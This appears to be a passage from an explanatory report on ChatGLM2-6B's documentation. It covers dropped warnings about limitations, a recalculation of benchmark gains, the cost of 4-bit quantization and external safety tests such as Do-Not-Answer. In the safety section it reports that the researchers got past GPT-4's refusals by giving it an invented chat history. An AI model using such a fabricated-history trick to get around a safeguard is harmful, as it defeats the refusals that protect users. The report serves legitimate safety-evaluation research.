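| Weakness | ChatGLM-6B, Chinese README | ChatGLM2-6B, README |
|---|---|---|
| Small size | Weak memory and language ability, wrong facts, poor at mathematics and programming | No guarantee of accuracy; no particular tasks named |
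| Randomness | Mentioned in the disclaimer | Mentioned in the disclaimer |
| Harmful or biased content | The model may produce both | Not mentioned |
| English | Much worse than Chinese; answers may mix the two languages or contradict the Chinese answer | Not mentioned |
| Easily misled | Yes, including about its own identity | Yes, without details |
| Long texts | Gradual decline beyond 2,048 tokens (in another section) | Limited understanding of very long documents (English version) |

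The developers illustrated two of the four items in the old section. The five images in THUDM's folder show a factual error, a mathematical error and three cases of "self-confusion", whose file names mention Google, OpenAI and Tencent. Misleading prompts had apparently caused the model to generate text linking itself to each company. The developers wrote that they would not show an example of harmful content because it might offend readers.

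Examples like these let a reader see what a failure looks like before building anything. The ChatGLM2-6B README gives examples only of improvements. It also lacks the invitation in the first model's README to send in bad answers through a feedback program.

The developers had some reason to drop the item on English. On 15 May 2023 they released version 1.1 of the first model, trained on more English material. According to THUDM's English README for that model, this solved the problem of Chinese words in English answers. The old warning stayed in the Chinese README, which also announced the fix. The English README had no limitations section, so the people most likely to write to the model in English could not read the warning.

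Dropping the item on harmful and biased content is harder to defend. The developers had warned that the first model was only at an early stage of alignment with human intentions. The first model carried this warning even though it had been trained on human preferences, and the developers published no measurements showing that the second model was safer. They may have thought that the second model's own training on human preferences had dealt with the problem.

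Short warnings were common at the time. Baichuan, a Chinese AI company that competes with Zhipu, warns on its Baichuan2-7B-Chat model card of "unforeseeable issues" due to the complexity of the model and data, but doesn't mention inaccurate answers. The ChatGLM2-6B statement is more informative than Baichuan's warning but less so than the developers' own earlier list.

### Scores on four benchmarks

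The README supports its performance claims with four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in English on subjects from law to physics, and C-Eval is a similar set in Chinese. GSM8K has school math word problems, and BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) has difficult reasoning tasks in English.

| Benchmark (% correct) | ChatGLM-6B | ChatGLM2-6B, base model | ChatGLM2-6B, chat model |
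|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 40.63 | 47.86 | 45.46 |
| C-Eval | 38.9 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| GSM8K | 4.82 | 32.37 | 28.05 |
| BBH | 18.73 | 33.68 | 30.00 |

The test conditions varied by benchmark and model. On MMLU and C-Eval, the developers gave the base model a few solved questions and asked only for the answer. They gave chat models no solved questions and had them write out their reasoning before answering. ChatGLM-6B is a chat model, so it was presumably tested this way too. On GSM8K and BBH, the developers gave all three models solved examples with the reasoning written out.

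These scores illustrate the general warning about accuracy. The chat model got about 72 of every 100 school mathematics problems wrong. On MMLU, it scored lower in science and technology (40.06%) than in the social sciences (51.61%). Random guessing among four options would score about 25%.

The chat model scored below the base model on every benchmark. On GSM8K and BBH, where both models were tested under the same conditions, the gap was about four percentage points. The dialogue training probably made the model somewhat worse at these tasks.

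The developers also translated 500 of the GSM8K problems into Chinese with software and had people proofread them. ChatGLM-6B scored slightly higher in Chinese (5.85%) than in English (4.82%), while the ChatGLM2-6B chat model scored clearly lower in Chinese (20.45%) than in English (28.05%). English was no longer the weaker language, at least in mathematics, which gives some support to the decision to drop that warning. But the two scores are not strictly comparable, because the translated problems were only part of the full set.

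#### The version that fits on a small graphics card

The long conversations that the developers advertise for a 6 GB graphics card require the 4-bit version of the model. In their tests, going from 16-bit to 4-bit precision lowered the model's score from 45.47% to 43.13% on MMLU and from 53.57% to 50.30% on C-Eval's development set.

The developers call this loss acceptable, and for casual conversation it probably is. But the MMLU score of 43.13% is only 2.5 points above the one they list for the first model. Someone who upgraded on a 6 GB card could hold much longer conversations and perhaps get better results in mathematics, but gained little on this test of general knowledge.

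#### A competitor's results

Baichuan listed ChatGLM2-6B in its results table with scores of 45.90% on MMLU, 50.20% on C-Eval and 31.65% on BBH. All three are within two points of the README's scores for the chat model, although Baichuan used a different number of solved examples. As a competitor, Baichuan had no reason to inflate these scores, so the README's scores are probably sound.

The same table supports the developers' claim that the model is strongly competitive with others of its size on exam questions in Chinese, but not on difficult reasoning in English. On C-Eval, it was far ahead of Meta's LLaMA2-7B, which scored 28.90%. The two scored about the same on MMLU. On BBH, though, LLaMA2-7B scored 39.16%, and ChatGLM2-6B came sixth of the seven models with six or seven billion parameters. A short warning about difficult reasoning in English would have been fair to English-speaking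 users.

### Checking the headline gains

In the first item of the feature list, the developers summarize the improvement over ChatGLM-6B in four percentages. They are relative gains. A rise from 40 to 50 points, for example, counts as 25%. The scores in the README make it possible to recalculate them:

| Benchmark | Headline gain | Base model against ChatGLM-6B | Chat model against ChatGLM-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
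| MMLU | +23% | +18% | +12% |
| C-Eval | +33% | +33% | +29% |
| GSM8K | +571% | +572% | +482% |
| BBH | +60% | +80% | +60% |

The gains on C-Eval and GSM8K match the base model's, apart from a one-point rounding difference on GSM8K. The gain on BBH matches the chat model's, and the gain on MMLU matches neither.

The 23% figure may come from a number taken from the wrong table. The base model's MMLU score, 47.86, is 23.0% higher than 38.9, but 38.9 is ChatGLM-6B's score on C-Eval, not MMLU. The developers may also have used an older MMLU score for ChatGLM-6B that they later replaced. The documents don't show which explanation, if either, is correct. The 23% figure was still on the Hugging Face card in August 2026.

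The mixture looks more like carelessness than a plan to exaggerate, since developers who wanted the most impressive numbers would have used the base model's 80% on BBH. Still, three of the four headline gains are higher than the chat model's. The last column is the one that matters to most users, because the sample code loads the chat model. It is also the fairer comparison on MMLU and C-Eval, because it compares two chat models, presumably under the same conditions.

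The "+571%" gain on GSM8K is correct for the base model, but it is so large because the first model solved almost none of the problems. The base model still failed on two thirds of them, so a reader who sees only the percentage on the card could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model is good at mathematics.

The advertised 42% increase in speed is correct on an A100, a graphics processor for data centers, where ChatGLM-6B generated 31.49 tokens per second and ChatGLM2-6B generated 44.62. Speeds on a home computer would be different.

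### Tests of harmful answers

The README's evaluations cover ability, speed and memory use. The developers report no tests of harmful output, bias or how often the model refuses dangerous requests. Outside researchers tested some of these within about two months of the release.

In *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 939 questions that a responsible model should decline to answer as asked. The questions cover twelve types of harm, including leaks of private information, help with illegal activities, hate speech, and false medical or legal information. The team used GPT-4 to write them. When it refused, as it often did, they gave it an invented chat history in which it had already begun to list such questions.

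They then asked six models the questions and labeled the 5,634 answers by hand. An answer counted as safe if the model refused, disputed the question's premise, or gave general advice with a suitable caution. An answer that simply did what the question asked generally counted as harmful.

| Model | Harmful answers out of 939 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | 3 | 0.3% |
| ChatGPT | 14 | 1.5% |
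| Claude | 16 | 1.7% |
| GPT-4 | 23 | 2.4% |
| Vicuna (7B) | 52 | 5.5% |
| ChatGLM2 | 85 | 9.1% |

ChatGLM2 ranked last, though it answered about 91% of the questions safely. The team lists it as a seven-billion-parameter model but almost certainly means ChatGLM2-6B, the open-weight model closest to that size. The questions were plain, and someone who used tricks to get around the model's safeguards could probably have obtained more harmful answers.

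LLaMA-2 is about the same size as ChatGLM2-6B but gave the fewest harmful answers of all the models. Small size therefore can't be the main reason why a model helps with a dangerous request, although it is a good explanation for wrong facts. Training probably matters more. Wang and colleagues note that Meta's team had collected a large number of safety-related prompts for LLaMA-2. The developers of ChatGLM2-6B could have warned about harmful answers separately, as they had done for the first model.

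Answer length is a poor guide to safety. When asked for help with an illegal activity, GPT-4 replied in 12 words on average, usually with a direct refusal, and ChatGLM2 replied in 98. But LLaMA-2 averaged 144 words and was the safest.

The study has limits as evidence about ChatGLM2-6B. The questions were in English, while many of the model's users write in Chinese. The team did not test ChatGLM-6B, so the results can't show whether ChatGLM2-6B was safer than its predecessor. A model that refused every request would also get a perfect score, because the test set has no questions that deserve a direct answer.

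*A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models* (2024) raises a related objection, that the original labeling rule works only if no question in the set should get a direct answer, and that it doesn't identify what makes an answer harmful. The paper proposes asking one to five specific questions about each answer, depending on the type of risk. Those results would be more useful to the Hangzhou shop than a total of 85, because the shop would need a different remedy if the bot gave away customers' addresses than if it gave dangerous medical advice.

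The developers could later have added safety results of their own, but the documentation for ChatGLM2-6B still contains none. In both READMEs they promise a technical report on the model "soon", and the promise was still in the Chinese version in October 2025. In the READMEs and the card, they also ask users to cite Team GLM's 2024 paper on the whole model family, from GLM-130B to GLM-4, but they report no safety results from it.
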